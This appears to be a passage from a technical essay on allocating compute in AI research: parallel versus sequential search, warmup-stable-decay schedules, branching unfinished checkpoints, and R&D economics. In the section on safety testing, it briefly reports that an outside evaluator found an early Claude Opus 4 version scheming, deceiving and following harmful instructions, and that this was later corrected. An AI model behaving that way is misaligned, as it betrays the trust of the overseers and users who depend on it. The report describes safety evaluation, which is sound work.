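|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.99 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.99 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.97 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.91 | 1/16 |

The last column assumes that all attempts take equally long and that every line has its own machine.

Chi and colleagues conclude that depth matters more than breadth, because the single long line did best. But their results are also encouraging for a team that is short of time. Without extra compute, eight lines finish in an eighth of the time and lose only 3 percent, and 16 lines finish in a sixteenth of the time and lose 9 percent. The loss grows quickly between 8 and 16 lines, which suggests that 16 attempts are too few for some of these tasks.

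The 9 percent also understates the loss from using short lines, because it is a share of the whole score, not of the improvement. If the starting design scores 0.60 and the best result scores 1.00, a drop to 0.91 loses 0.09 of the 0.40 improvement, or almost a quarter.

Short lines do well because most of the gains come early. In a separate test with 500 attempts on each of the 47 tasks, most improvements came within the first 30 or so attempts. The chance that attempt $t$ would set a new best fell roughly as $1/t$, and the size of the $k$-th improvement fell roughly as $1/k$. At these rates, a line makes about three improvements in 16 attempts and about six in 256. If the first improvement has size 1, the first three total 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 and the first six total 2.45, so a 16-attempt line gets about three quarters of the gain of a 256-attempt line. Choosing the best of 16 such short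 lines recovers some of the rest.

The $1/t$ pattern does not show that the model was learning from its results. In a series of unrelated random attempts, the $t$-th also has a one-in-$t$ chance of being the best so far, so 500 attempts would produce about 6.8 improvements on average, close to the median of seven in the test. The comparison of splits is better evidence of learning, since unrelated attempts would score the same however they were divided into lines.

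### Dividing 512 attempts into rounds

Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, tested parallel attempts that can each build on the previous round. A language model writes $N$ variations of the best program so far, any improvement becomes the new starting point, and this repeats for $T$ rounds. They held the total number of attempts, $N \times T$, fixed and ran each split between $N$ and $T$ ten times.

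The three tasks were packing 26 circles into a square, spreading 16 points as evenly as possible, and placing 11 points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. The table gives average scores for 512 attempts, and a score of 1 matches a published record. The models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The last column shows best-of-N, which uses no feedback.

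| Task | Model | 512 rounds of 1 | 256 of 2 | 128 of 4 | 64 of 8 | 1 of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 8B | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| Circles | 14B | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.954 | 0.939 | 0.926 |
| Spreading points | 8B | 0.820 | 0.905 | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.944 |
| Spreading points | 14B | 0.974 | 0.945 | 0.929 | 0.948 | 0.867 |
| Triangle | 8B | 0.644 | 0.678 | 0.550 | 0.549 | 0.339 |

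On the triangle task, best-of-N, which makes independent attempts without feedback, scored only half as high as the best split between parallel and sequential attempts, so feedback was essential there. When the smaller model packed circles, best-of-N's disadvantage was small enough that it could be chance. When the same model spread out points, a single line of 512 sequential attempts did worst.

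Xing and colleagues fitted a rule to the average score $V$:

$$1 - V = K \, N^{\,b} \, T^{\,a + c \ln N}$$

The left side measures how far the score is from the record, and $K$ is a constant. If $a$ and $b$ were equal and $c$ were zero, only the total number of attempts would matter. For circle packing with the 8B model, $a$ is −0.60, $b$ is −0.50 and $c$ is close to zero. With half as many rounds, reaching the same score takes about 2.3 times as many attempts per round, or roughly 15 percent more attempts in total. On the triangle task, $a$ is more than twice as large as $b$, so it is much harder to make up for fewer rounds with more attempts per round.

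For spreading points, $c$ is clearly negative, which means that depth and breadth work better together than either does alone. Under the rule, the best split of 512 attempts is about 15 rounds of 33 for the 8B model and 56 rounds of nine for the 14B model. These splits are only a rough guide, because in the table the 14B model did better with 512 rounds of one than with 64 rounds of eight. Xing and colleagues describe the rule as a summary of their data, not a way to predict new cases.

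The code that the 8B model wrote explains much of the variation. In circle packing, programs that called a standard numerical optimizer scored close to 1, while programs that placed the circles in fixed rows stayed below about 0.9. One sequential run placed circles in rows for 437 rounds and reached 0.82. The next attempt was the first to use an optimizer, and it scored 0.98. For spreading points, a simple construction with two rings usually did better than an optimizer. One run adopted an optimizer program in round eight, with a score of 0.67, and found nothing better in the remaining 504 rounds.

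Trying many approaches in the first round makes it more likely that at least one attempt uses the right approach, which later rounds can refine. A long sequence of single attempts may start with the wrong approach and never switch to another.

### Starting many lines and dropping the weak ones

One way to avoid committing too early is to start several lines and give more attempts to those that do well. Xing and colleagues ran ten lines and used a bandit method to choose which one to continue next. With the 8B model, this raised the average score on the triangle task from 0.68 to 0.87, although with a wide margin of error. But with four attempts per round, ordinary search beat it on both the triangle and the point-spreading task. The method also continues only one line at a time, so even when it improves the result, it does not shorten the wait.

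Gupta, Lei and colleagues (*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, 2026) compared 30 ways of organizing a search, using more than 3.1 million attempts. The setups differed in how they divided attempts between breadth and depth and in how they chose which earlier solution to build on. The baseline always built on the best solution so far, as in the tests by Xing and colleagues. Across 12 combinations of model and mathematical problem, no setup reliably beat this baseline, and whether breadth or depth worked better depended on the combination.

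A run's score partway through gave some indication of its final score. Halfway through, the rank correlation between current and final scores was above 0.7 in 11 of the 12 combinations. But after a tenth of the run, it was between 0 and 0.47, too weak to justify dropping many lines.

Gupta and colleagues then used their recorded runs to simulate a search that starts 12 lines with different setups and keeps five after a quarter of the run, two after half, and one after three quarters. This search uses as much compute as five complete runs and, with 12 machines, takes as long as one. It averaged 85.8 percent, compared with 84.4 percent for five complete runs of the baseline and 84.5 percent for five different setups run to the end. The gain is small, and cutting more lines early can give worse results than the baseline. On one combination, keeping only one of 17 lines after the first quarter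 scored 45 percent, while five complete baseline runs scored 56 percent.

### How much each attempt needs

Running many lines of experiments is wasteful if each is too short to make progress. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured where this limit lies for six leading models released between May 2025 and March 2026. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares one long attempt at a task with up to ten independent attempts that shared the same total budget, measured in tokens the model read and wrote rather than in experiments. The middle columns show the share of tasks solved with the largest budget tested.

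| Test | One attempt | Ten attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

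For software repairs, ten attempts beat one only when each had at least 2.3 million tokens. Splitting the budget began to help at far fewer tokens on the two sets of questions, which involve no files or tools and so leave a new attempt little to rebuild.

These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds, so they apply only if someone can recognize the right answer. The benefit tended to shrink with newer models, which made better use of one long attempt. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten attempts than with one long one, although that test had only 12 problems.

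### Tests on AI research

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared rounds with best-of-N on a real research problem. The system prompts a language model for 80 ideas to improve the training of a small language model, writes the code for each, and trains all the versions in parallel for 25 minutes. In the next round, it gives the model earlier ideas with their results, and the model combines some of the successful ones and proposes new ones.

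One experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the first three rounds of the search with feedback to best-of-N at the same totals of 80, 160 and 240 ideas. The two methods performed about equally in the first round, and the search with feedback was clearly ahead from the second round on. The comparison covered only one model and one task, and did not extend to the search's full ten rounds.

Over ten rounds, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found the best recipe, which cut the time to train the small model to a set loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. The human record was 2.1 minutes. Ten rounds of training take a little over four hours, while training 800 versions one after another would take two weeks. Opus found its best idea in the last round, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early. On a second task, training a model to solve mathematics problems, Sonnet found the best recipe overall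 in the third round. Extra rounds therefore help only if the model proposing the experiments can still learn from them.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a similar contrast between agents left to plan their own work in *Automating ML for Science*. Each agent had eight GPUs and 12 hours to improve the best published model on each of 20 scientific benchmarks, ranging from forest carbon to power grids. Claude Opus 4.6 kept reading results and revising its plans for the full 12 hours. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, committed early to a long script and then waited for it to finish. Claude's average improvement was 10.4 percent, and Codex's was 4.4 percent.

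The models differ in many other respects, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two ways of working. Results also varied between runs, and Zhong and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, warn against reading the averages as a ranking. When they gave both agents extra instructions for generating ideas, managing experiments and checking progress at set times, Codex's average rose to 8.1 percent and Opus's to 20.1 percent. Opus's average rose by just as large a proportion as Codex's, so the improvement cannot come only from breaking the habit of committing and waiting.

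### When breadth can replace depth

The studies support running several attempts at a time, with enough rounds to learn from them. Replacing one long line of experiments with a few shorter ones often does little harm, but giving up feedback entirely can do a lot of harm on hard tasks. None of these tasks resembles the worst cases in the theory of parallel search, where even running a huge number of attempts at once barely reduces the number of rounds.

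A hard problem can favor many short lines or one long one, depending on why it is hard. Many short lines help when the right approach is rare but easy to refine, as in spreading points with the 8B model, while one long line helps when a solution needs a long series of refinements, as in the triangle task. A team often cannot tell which kind of problem it has until it has run some experiments.

The evidence on sharing results is mixed too. AIRA2's eight workers soon stopped improving when they started every attempt from scratch, whereas the independent lines in *Frontier-Eng* lost little by not sharing, probably because each line still learned from its own attempts. If sharing leads every attempt to build on the same leading attempt, one poor choice can hold back the whole search.

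Better models seem to gain more from additional sequential rounds. The results of McFadyen and colleagues fit this pattern, as does Opus's good use of ten rounds. With 512 rounds of one attempt each, the 14B model did better in both point-spreading and circle packing than the 8B model's pattern would suggest. Meta's small Llama 3.1 model gained nothing from extra rounds in circle packing. If the trend continues, independent restarts will become a weaker substitute for sequential work as research agents improve.

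Most of these tasks can be scored quickly and exactly, but much research cannot. A program can measure a circle packing almost instantly and get the same answer every time. A training run may take days, its score is noisy, and a better score may not mean a more useful model. Noise makes it harder to pick the best of many short lines, but it can also cause a long line to build on improvements that are not real. The experiment by Si and colleagues comes closest to ordinary AI research, but each of its results took only 25 minutes of training.

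## Overlapping pretraining, post-training and evaluation

Teams can also save time by running project stages in parallel. Post-training can't finish before pretraining does, but much of the work goes into developing the recipe: collecting example answers, writing tasks and the programs that grade them, and choosing settings. A team can do this on an unfinished model and apply the recipe to the finished one later.

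### Branching from an unfinished model

The procedure has five steps:

1. Save a checkpoint and let the main run continue.
2. Copy the checkpoint to other machines.
3. Train the copy a little longer while lowering its learning rate to almost zero, so that it behaves like a finished model.
4. Develop the post-training recipe and the tests on this copy.
5. When the main run ends, apply the recipe to the final model and repeat the tests.

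If a developer publishes a checkpoint with the optimizer's running averages, even outsiders can branch from the run. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained its open model *OLMo 2 1B* on 4 trillion tokens and then put it through *mid-training*, a short final stage on selected text during which the learning rate fell to zero. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated mid-training from Ai2's checkpoint with a few documents replaced and everything else in the original order, to measure the effect of those documents. The branch processed 50 billion tokens, a little over 1 percent of the model's full training.

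Lowering the learning rate on a branch takes extra compute. SmolLM3's main run took 30 days. To get a finished version of the model from halfway through that run, its developers could have branched after 13.5 days and lowered the rate over the next day and a half. On a second set of 384 GPUs, this would have used about 13,800 GPU-hours, or 5 percent of the main run's compute, and cost roughly $35,000. With 96 extra GPUs, it would have taken six days. A team with no spare machines would have to pause the main run instead.

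### Why the learning-rate schedule matters

For years, most developers of language models lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve spanning the whole run. Halfway through such a run, the rate is typically still 55 percent of its maximum, so a checkpoint from that point scores worse than a model whose schedule was planned for that length. Extending a finished run is also difficult, because the final rate is too low for much further progress and raising it again makes the loss jump.

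Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, proposed a schedule called warmup-stable-decay (WSD), which resembles earlier ones for image models. For a run of $S$ steps, the learning rate at step $n$ is

$$\eta(n) = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\, n/W & \text{if } n < W \\ \eta_{\max} & \text{if } W \le n < T \\ \eta_{\max}\, f(n) & \text{if } T \le n \le S \end{cases}$$

The learning rate rises for $W$ steps, stays at its maximum until step $T$, and then falls as $f$ goes from 1 to nearly 0. The first two stages do not depend on the total length of the run, so a team can start the decay from any checkpoint in the stable stage.

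Hu and colleagues tested the schedule on a model with 36 million parameters. The loss fell sharply during the decay and ended at or below the loss of a cosine run of the same length. They could then go back to the checkpoint from before the decay, train longer at the high rate, and match a longer cosine run. A decay over 10 percent of the tokens was enough for the best results, while 2.5 percent was too short.

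*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) confirmed this with larger models. At 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the average benchmark score was 46.2 when the learning rate decayed over the last 20 percent of training and 46.3 with a cosine schedule. In a long run of a smaller model, a decay over the last 5 percent almost matched cosine. The study's only test at 8 billion parameters was short, at 12 billion tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls WSD the emerging standard for pretraining.

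At a high learning rate, the parameters jump around too much to settle at a low loss. In the 2024 study, the loss also fell smoothly along a straight line from a model's parameters before the decay to its parameters after it. This suggests that the decay takes the model to the bottom of a valley it has already reached, which is why a decayed branch fairly represents what the main run has learned so far.

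Reusing one run also greatly reduces the compute that some experiments need. Suppose a team wants to train a model of one size on 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter. Four separate runs take 10 + 15 + 20 + 25 = 70 units of compute. With WSD and a 10 percent decay, the team needs one stable run of 22.5 units and four decays of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, or 29.5 in total. With enough machines, both plans take as long as the longest run, so the team saves compute but no time. *Chinchilla*, a 2022 DeepMind study, measured how models of many sizes improve with more text. The 2024 study estimates that reusing runs this way would have cut the whole project's compute from $5.59 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to $2.36 \times 10^{23}$.

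Averaging the parameters of several recent checkpoints can sometimes replace the decay, because it cancels much of the jumping. In the 2024 study, averaging improved a model trained at a constant rate but did not fully match a decay. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that averaged models beat decayed ones early in training and were about equal later. *WSM* (2025) gives a theoretical reason, showing that a suitable weighted average approximates a given decay.

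According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA averaged checkpoints to track a model as it trained on 25 trillion tokens, which gave a better view of the model's quality without separate learning-rate decay runs. NVIDIA still lowered the learning rate over the last 5 trillion tokens. Averages over 1 trillion tokens or more did not beat the decayed model, but NVIDIA chose an average over 500 billion tokens for post-training.

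### Choosing data with short decay runs

Researchers can also use a decay branch to measure how much a new dataset helps. For Llama 3, Meta took an 8-billion-parameter model that was halfway through training and lowered its learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens, 30 percent of them from the dataset under test. Several branches can start from the same checkpoint at once, one for each dataset. The results did not always hold for larger models. Adding the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks during the decay clearly helped the 8-billion-parameter model but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model.

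*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how Ai2 organized this work for a later model. Researchers tested individual data sources in "microanneals", decay runs of 5 to 10 billion tokens. Whenever the team had enough results, it combined the promising sources into a candidate mixture and trained on it for the full 100 billion tokens. It ran five major rounds of these larger tests while the microanneals continued. The larger tests could reveal sources that worked well alone but badly together. The team also post-trained the resulting models, because the mixture that scores best before post-training may not score best afterward.

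*MergeMix* (2026) chooses a data mixture by averaging models, which replaces many of the training runs. It trains a separate model on each type of data, averages the models in different proportions, and tests each average to find the best mixture. Trying another mixture requires no further training.

### When an early start saves time

Manufacturers face the same decision when they make tools for a product whose design is still changing, or build a factory before anyone has proven the product. In 1997, Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney published *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, which they applied to electronic pagers and car doors. In its simplest form, the trade-off is

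$$\text{time saved} = s - \mathbb{E}[R(s)]$$

Here the later stage starts $s$ days early, and $R(s)$ is the number of days of rework needed once the final information arrives. Rework usually increases with $s$ because earlier information is less reliable. Starting another day earlier is worthwhile only if it adds less than a day of expected rework.

Suppose a project has 90 days of pretraining, 60 of post-training and 30 of evaluation. Assume also that if post-training starts $s$ days early, the team has to redo a share $s/60$ of the early work. The expected rework is then $s^2/60$ days.

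| Days early | Expected rework | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 40 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 |

The best plan is to start post-training 30 days early, on a branch of the pretraining run that is ready on day 60. To make the branch, the team saves a checkpoint on day 54 and trains it for six more days while decaying the learning rate. This takes as many machines as the main run uses and adds about 7 percent to the compute for pretraining. If evaluation consists of 20 days of building tests and ten days of running them on the final model, the team can build the tests during the last 20 days of post-training and later spend five days revising them.

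| Stage | In sequence | Overlapped |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Days 1–90 | Days 1–90 |
| Post-training | Days 91–150 | Days 61–135 |
| Evaluation | Days 151–180 | Days 116–150 |

The project finishes 30 days sooner, although the staff do 20 more days of work. Better early information would save more time, but if the final post-training run and the final tests each take ten days, the project cannot take less than 110 days, because they have to follow pretraining, one after the other.

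An early start can also make a project longer. Lin, in *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development*, simulated a mobile phone project in which one company designed the phone in Shanghai and another made the molds in Shenzhen. Some design changes affected many parts of a mold. If the companies could coordinate a change in less than 15 days, the best plan was to start making molds as soon as a preliminary design existed, but if coordination took 25 days, it was better to wait until day 16. *Communication and Uncertainty in Concurrent Engineering* also includes the time teams spend informing each other, since this communication reduces rework but causes some delay. Terwiesch and Loch (1999), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities*, examined 140 completed electronics projects and concluded that overlap helps more when a project settles its main uncertainties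 early.

The right kind of overlap depends on how soon the early information settles and how much rework a late change causes. Bogus, Molenaar and Diekmann (2006), in *Strategies for overlapping dependent design activities*, summarize the advice of Krishnan and his coauthors for the four possible cases:

| Early information settles | Rework after a change | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly | Little | Share preliminary results and finalize them early |
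| Slowly | Little | Share preliminary results and update them |
| Quickly | Much | Finalize the information early, then start |
| Slowly | Much | Split the work into smaller tasks |

In model development, the conversation format settles quickly, and changing it late would mean converting all the example answers, so a team should choose it before writing them. The best settings for reinforcement learning are harder to know early because they depend on what the final model can already do. A team can build the tasks and grading programs first and leave most of the tuning until later.

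Bogus and colleagues also describe "overdesign", in which engineers make a generous assumption and proceed, as highway designers do with stormwater pipes. A team preparing tests could likewise write questions far too hard for the current checkpoint, so that the final model does not answer all of them.

### Moving fine-tuning to a newer model

A team that has fine-tuned an early checkpoint may be able to reuse the result itself as well as the recipe. Let $m_s$ be the early model and $m_s'$ its fine-tuned version. The difference between them shows how fine-tuning changed each parameter, and the team can add the same changes to a newer model $m_t$ with the same architecture:

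$$m_t' \approx m_t + (m_s' - m_s)$$

This takes one subtraction and one addition per parameter, with no training. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tried it on two versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters. They took the changes that turned Llama 3.0 into an assistant and added them to the untuned Llama 3.1. Its score for following instructions rose from 36.4 to 83.3 percent, compared with 80.5 percent for Meta's own fine-tuned version. Its score on competition mathematics rose only from 19.3 to 29.9 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Meta's version. The fine-tuned Llama 3.0 had scored 28.8 percent in mathematics, so the new model was still mostly limited by the old post-training.

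The method can save small teams a lot of repeated work. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on Turkish for 30,000 steps on four GPUs, then transferred the weight changes to Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1's score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7 to 43.2 percent, matching the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. The transfer did not help with Sinhala, because Llama 3.1 was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

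The most relevant test for a team working on an unfinished model used five checkpoints from a single training run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics problems and transferred the resulting weight changes between checkpoints. The table shows accuracy on grade-school word problems for the last checkpoint, taken at the end of mid-training.

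| Where the changes came from | Changes added | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 65.5% | 75.5% |
| Pretraining, 300,000 steps | 19.6% | 78.6% |
| Pretraining, 600,000 steps | 17.3% | 78.7% |
| End of pretraining | 70.3% | 78.8% |
| Halfway through mid-training | 77.1% | 77.2% |

Fine-tuning changes taken from halfway through mid-training worked slightly better than fine-tuning the final model directly, but changes from early pretraining ruined the final model. Lin and colleagues found that transfer works when the two models' parameters are close together and the loss stays low along the straight line between them. Mid-training seems to have moved the model far from its early checkpoints, so a branch that skips mid-training is a poor source of changes.

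Even the worst transfers recovered with further fine-tuning, and all four outperformed the model that had only been fine-tuned directly. Part of that advantage may come from extra training, since the transferred changes already reflected one pass of fine-tuning on the same problems. Lin and colleagues also found that models improved faster when training began from the transferred version. A team could therefore have a usable assistant within hours of the end of pretraining and run its tests on that version while fine-tuning it properly.

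### How well early checkpoints predict the final model

All of this saves time only if the early model responds to post-training much as the final one will. Post-training can improve simple skills very early in pretraining. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school word problems from about 2 to about 18 percent. But on some checkpoints from before 10 billion tokens, it worked with some random seeds and failed with others. A team might therefore wrongly reject a good recipe after trying it once on such a checkpoint.

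The study found that *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, can predict whether reinforcement learning will work and takes little compute to measure. Reinforcement learning has little to reinforce if the model never produces a correct answer.

Harder skills often depend on mid-training. *PRISM* (2026) tested six families of models and found that mid-training followed by reinforcement learning raised the average score on six benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Without mid-training, reinforcement learning was much less effective, and most models still scored near zero on a difficult mathematics contest. A team that tried its reinforcement learning recipe on a checkpoint from before mid-training could easily conclude that the recipe was useless.

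The same study shows why it helps to develop mid-training and post-training together. Adding science texts to mathematics and code in mid-training led to scores 17 to 28 points higher on graduate-level science questions after reinforcement learning. Similarly, *Amuro and Char* (2024) had found that longer pretraining can improve a model in ways that show only after ordinary fine-tuning. Benchmark scores from before post-training can therefore understate the value of a dataset or checkpoint.

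Some early advantages do last. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared a model that had gone through an extra 100 billion tokens of mid-training with one that had not. After fine-tuning, the model with the extra mid-training scored 63.2 percent on software repairs, and the other scored 61.2. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the scores were 63.0 and 60.4. The researchers call this a preliminary check, since 20 steps are too few to show what reinforcement learning would add.

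A later checkpoint is not always a better starting point for fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2 percent worse on several benchmarks after fine-tuning than the same model stopped at 2.3 trillion. The longer a model trains, the more sensitive its parameters become to any change, so fine-tuning damages more of what it has learned. The problem is worst when the fine-tuning task differs greatly from pretraining, and a recipe that works on an early checkpoint may then be too aggressive for the final model. The study did not determine how much the optimizer and the choice of data affect this.

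Too much fine-tuning can cause similar trouble for reinforcement learning. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started reinforcement learning from a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the fine-tuning data. The runs started after 1 and 16 passes collapsed. After one pass, the model used its tools often but had not learned to use them well. Work covered by *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) links poor results from overtrained checkpoints to low variety in their answers, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to choose from. That work also proposes measuring this variety before starting a run.

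Two checkpoints with the same score can also respond differently to reinforcement learning. In tests on robots, *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found that among checkpoints with similar success rates on a single attempt, those that solved more tasks when given many attempts did better after reinforcement learning. Choosing checkpoints partly by this measure gave better results than using later ones with higher average success. The measure did not work for ranking much earlier, weaker checkpoints.

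A team can reduce the risk by trying its recipes on two branches, for example one from halfway through pretraining and one from near the end. A recipe that does best on both is more likely to do best on the final model. If the ranking changes between branches, the team knows to leave that choice open. Testing the second branch requires another decay run and more post-training.

### Safety tests before the model is finished

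Developers also test unfinished models for dangerous abilities and harmful behavior. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a report published with the model in February 2025, describes tests on several versions, from an early one with minimal fine-tuning to the released one.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, shows what early testing can achieve. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that an early version schemed and deceived so often that it advised against using the model, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic's own tests had also shown that this version was too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and the company attributed most of Apollo's findings to this problem. It had accidentally left out a fine-tuning dataset meant to prevent it. Anthropic corrected the problem in later training and found large improvements when it tested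 again.

Early testing revealed the fault while there was still time to fix it, but Apollo's results did not describe the model Anthropic released. Evidence that the final model behaved better had to come from later tests. Later tests would also have been needed if the early version had done well, because further training can introduce a fault as easily as remove one.

Testing an early version for dangerous abilities has a similar limit. If it can already help with a cyberattack, the developer should expect the final model to do so too, and can start preparing safeguards. But the final model might be able to help even if the early version cannot, since mid-training and reinforcement learning can add abilities. The developer can write the tests, build the simulated computer systems and measure how well human experts do before the model is finished, but it still has to run the tests on the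 final parameters.

The developer can run most of these final tests at the same time on many copies of the model. The slowest may be a study with human participants. If the developer finds a serious problem, it has to train the model further before testing it again.

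## The economics of funding rival approaches at the same time

A team that does not know which of several approaches will succeed can fund two or more at once, expecting to abandon most of the work. Economists began to analyze this choice in the 1950s, when the US Air Force had to decide how many competing aircraft designs to fund.

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) presents a mathematical model of the problem, developed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. The model favors parallel projects when the technical advance is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. Language-model developers easily meet the last condition. For example, Hugging Face's small test run uses about a thousandth of the compute of SmolLM3's main run.

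### Nelson's fighter aircraft

In 1961 Nelson published a journal version with an example about a new fighter, which *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and test flights then show whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 0.4 probability of being good. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes only one design, and it picks a poor one only if none are good.

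With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

$$10 + 0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 100 = 90$$

and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor is only 0.36, so the expected cost is

$$20 + 0.64 \times 50 + 0.36 \times 100 = 88$$

and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. The second prototype saves money as well as time.

Adding a prototype to $n$ others changes the outcome only if all $n$ are poor and the new one is good. If $p$ is the chance that a design is good, $V$ is the value of having a good design instead of a poor one, and $c$ is the cost of a prototype, the extra one is worth building when

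$$p\,(1-p)^n\, V > c$$

If we count only money, $V$ is $50 million. The second prototype then saves $12 million on average and the third $7.2 million, so only the second pays for itself. But a good design also saves 30 months. If each month is worth $1 million, as Nelson assumed, $V$ rises to $80 million, which makes the third prototype worth building but not the fourth.

The example assumes that test flights always give the right answer, that one design's success doesn't change another's chances, and that the Air Force knows the probabilities. These assumptions don't reliably hold for machine-learning experiments, where a small run can give the wrong ranking of two architectures and several ideas can fail for the same reason. The example also makes parallel work look more expensive than it often is, because every prototype is carried to completion, whereas a team can often stop a weak training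 run early.

### Trying again after a failure

Scherer objects that Nelson compared parallel plans only with a single attempt. The Air Force could also build one prototype, drop it if it is poor, and build another. If it tries up to three designs this way and finishes the third whatever the tests show, the expected cost is $80.4 million and the expected time is 65.7 months. This sequential plan costs less than any of Nelson's parallel plans but takes longer, so saving time again means spending more money.

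The table adds a mixed plan, calculated in the same way.

| Plan | Cost, $ million | Months | Cost with delay at $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one at a time | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |
| Two at once, then three more if both are poor | 84.7 | 49.5 | 134.2 |

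The mixed plan is cheaper and faster than building two prototypes with no option to build more. The Air Force pays for the three extra prototypes only 36 percent of the time, and when it does, they usually keep it from finishing a poor design.

In 1966 Scherer worked out the cheapest way to reach a 95 percent chance of success within six periods when each project has a 5 percent chance of succeeding. The best plan was to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects in successive periods, stopping after the first success. The later rounds can be large because the team will probably not reach them, and the chance of needing the last 17 projects is 11 percent.

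Modest changes to this pattern barely affected the average number of projects needed. Running ten projects in every period, for example, would take an average of 23.8 projects and 2.4 periods, instead of 23.0 projects and 2.9 periods. Running all 60 at once would finish in one period but always take 60 projects. A team therefore doesn't need to be very precise about the size of each round, as long as it reads the results between rounds.

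A later calculation by Scherer includes the value of finishing early. Each trial costs $1,000, takes a year and has a 1 percent chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. The table gives the most profitable number of trials for each number of rounds, assuming the trials are split equally among the rounds and a 6 percent discount rate. The average number of trials is calculated from the other figures.

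| Rounds allowed | Trials per round | Average trials run | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 years |
| 2 | 87 | 123 | 83% | 1.42 years |
| 3 | 74 | 126 | 89% | 1.70 years |
| 4 | 66 | 127 | 93% | 1.92 years |

Allowing a second round raises the chance of success by 17 percentage points and the average number of trials by only 14 percent. Profits rise substantially with the second round but very little with further rounds.

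This calculation leaves out learning. Scherer found that learning strengthens the case for working in sequence when completed projects improve the chances of later ones, and the case for working in parallel when projects can help one another while they are still running. Research agents with a shared store of results, like those in AIRA2, can learn in both ways.

### What sets the right number

Speed is worth more when success brings larger benefits. Scherer criticizes Nelson's fixed charge for each month of delay because what a late project really loses is the benefit it would have brought during those months. If benefits arrive at a rate $v(t)$ from the completion date $T$ until a final date $H$, and finishing by $T$ costs $C(T)$, the best date maximizes

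$$\int_T^H v(t)\,e^{-rt}\,dt - C(T)$$

where $r$ is the discount rate. The team should keep paying for speed until finishing a day sooner costs as much as a day's benefits are worth. For a language model that competitors will soon overtake, $v(t)$ is high at first and then falls quickly, so a short delay can lose a large part of the total.

The chance of success and the cost per trial also matter. For a single round, the inequality from the fighter example gives the best number of approaches if they are independent and one success is enough.

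| Chance that each approach works | Success worth 100 trials | Success worth 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 20% | 14 | 24 |
| 5% | 32 | 77 |
| 1% | 0 | 230 |

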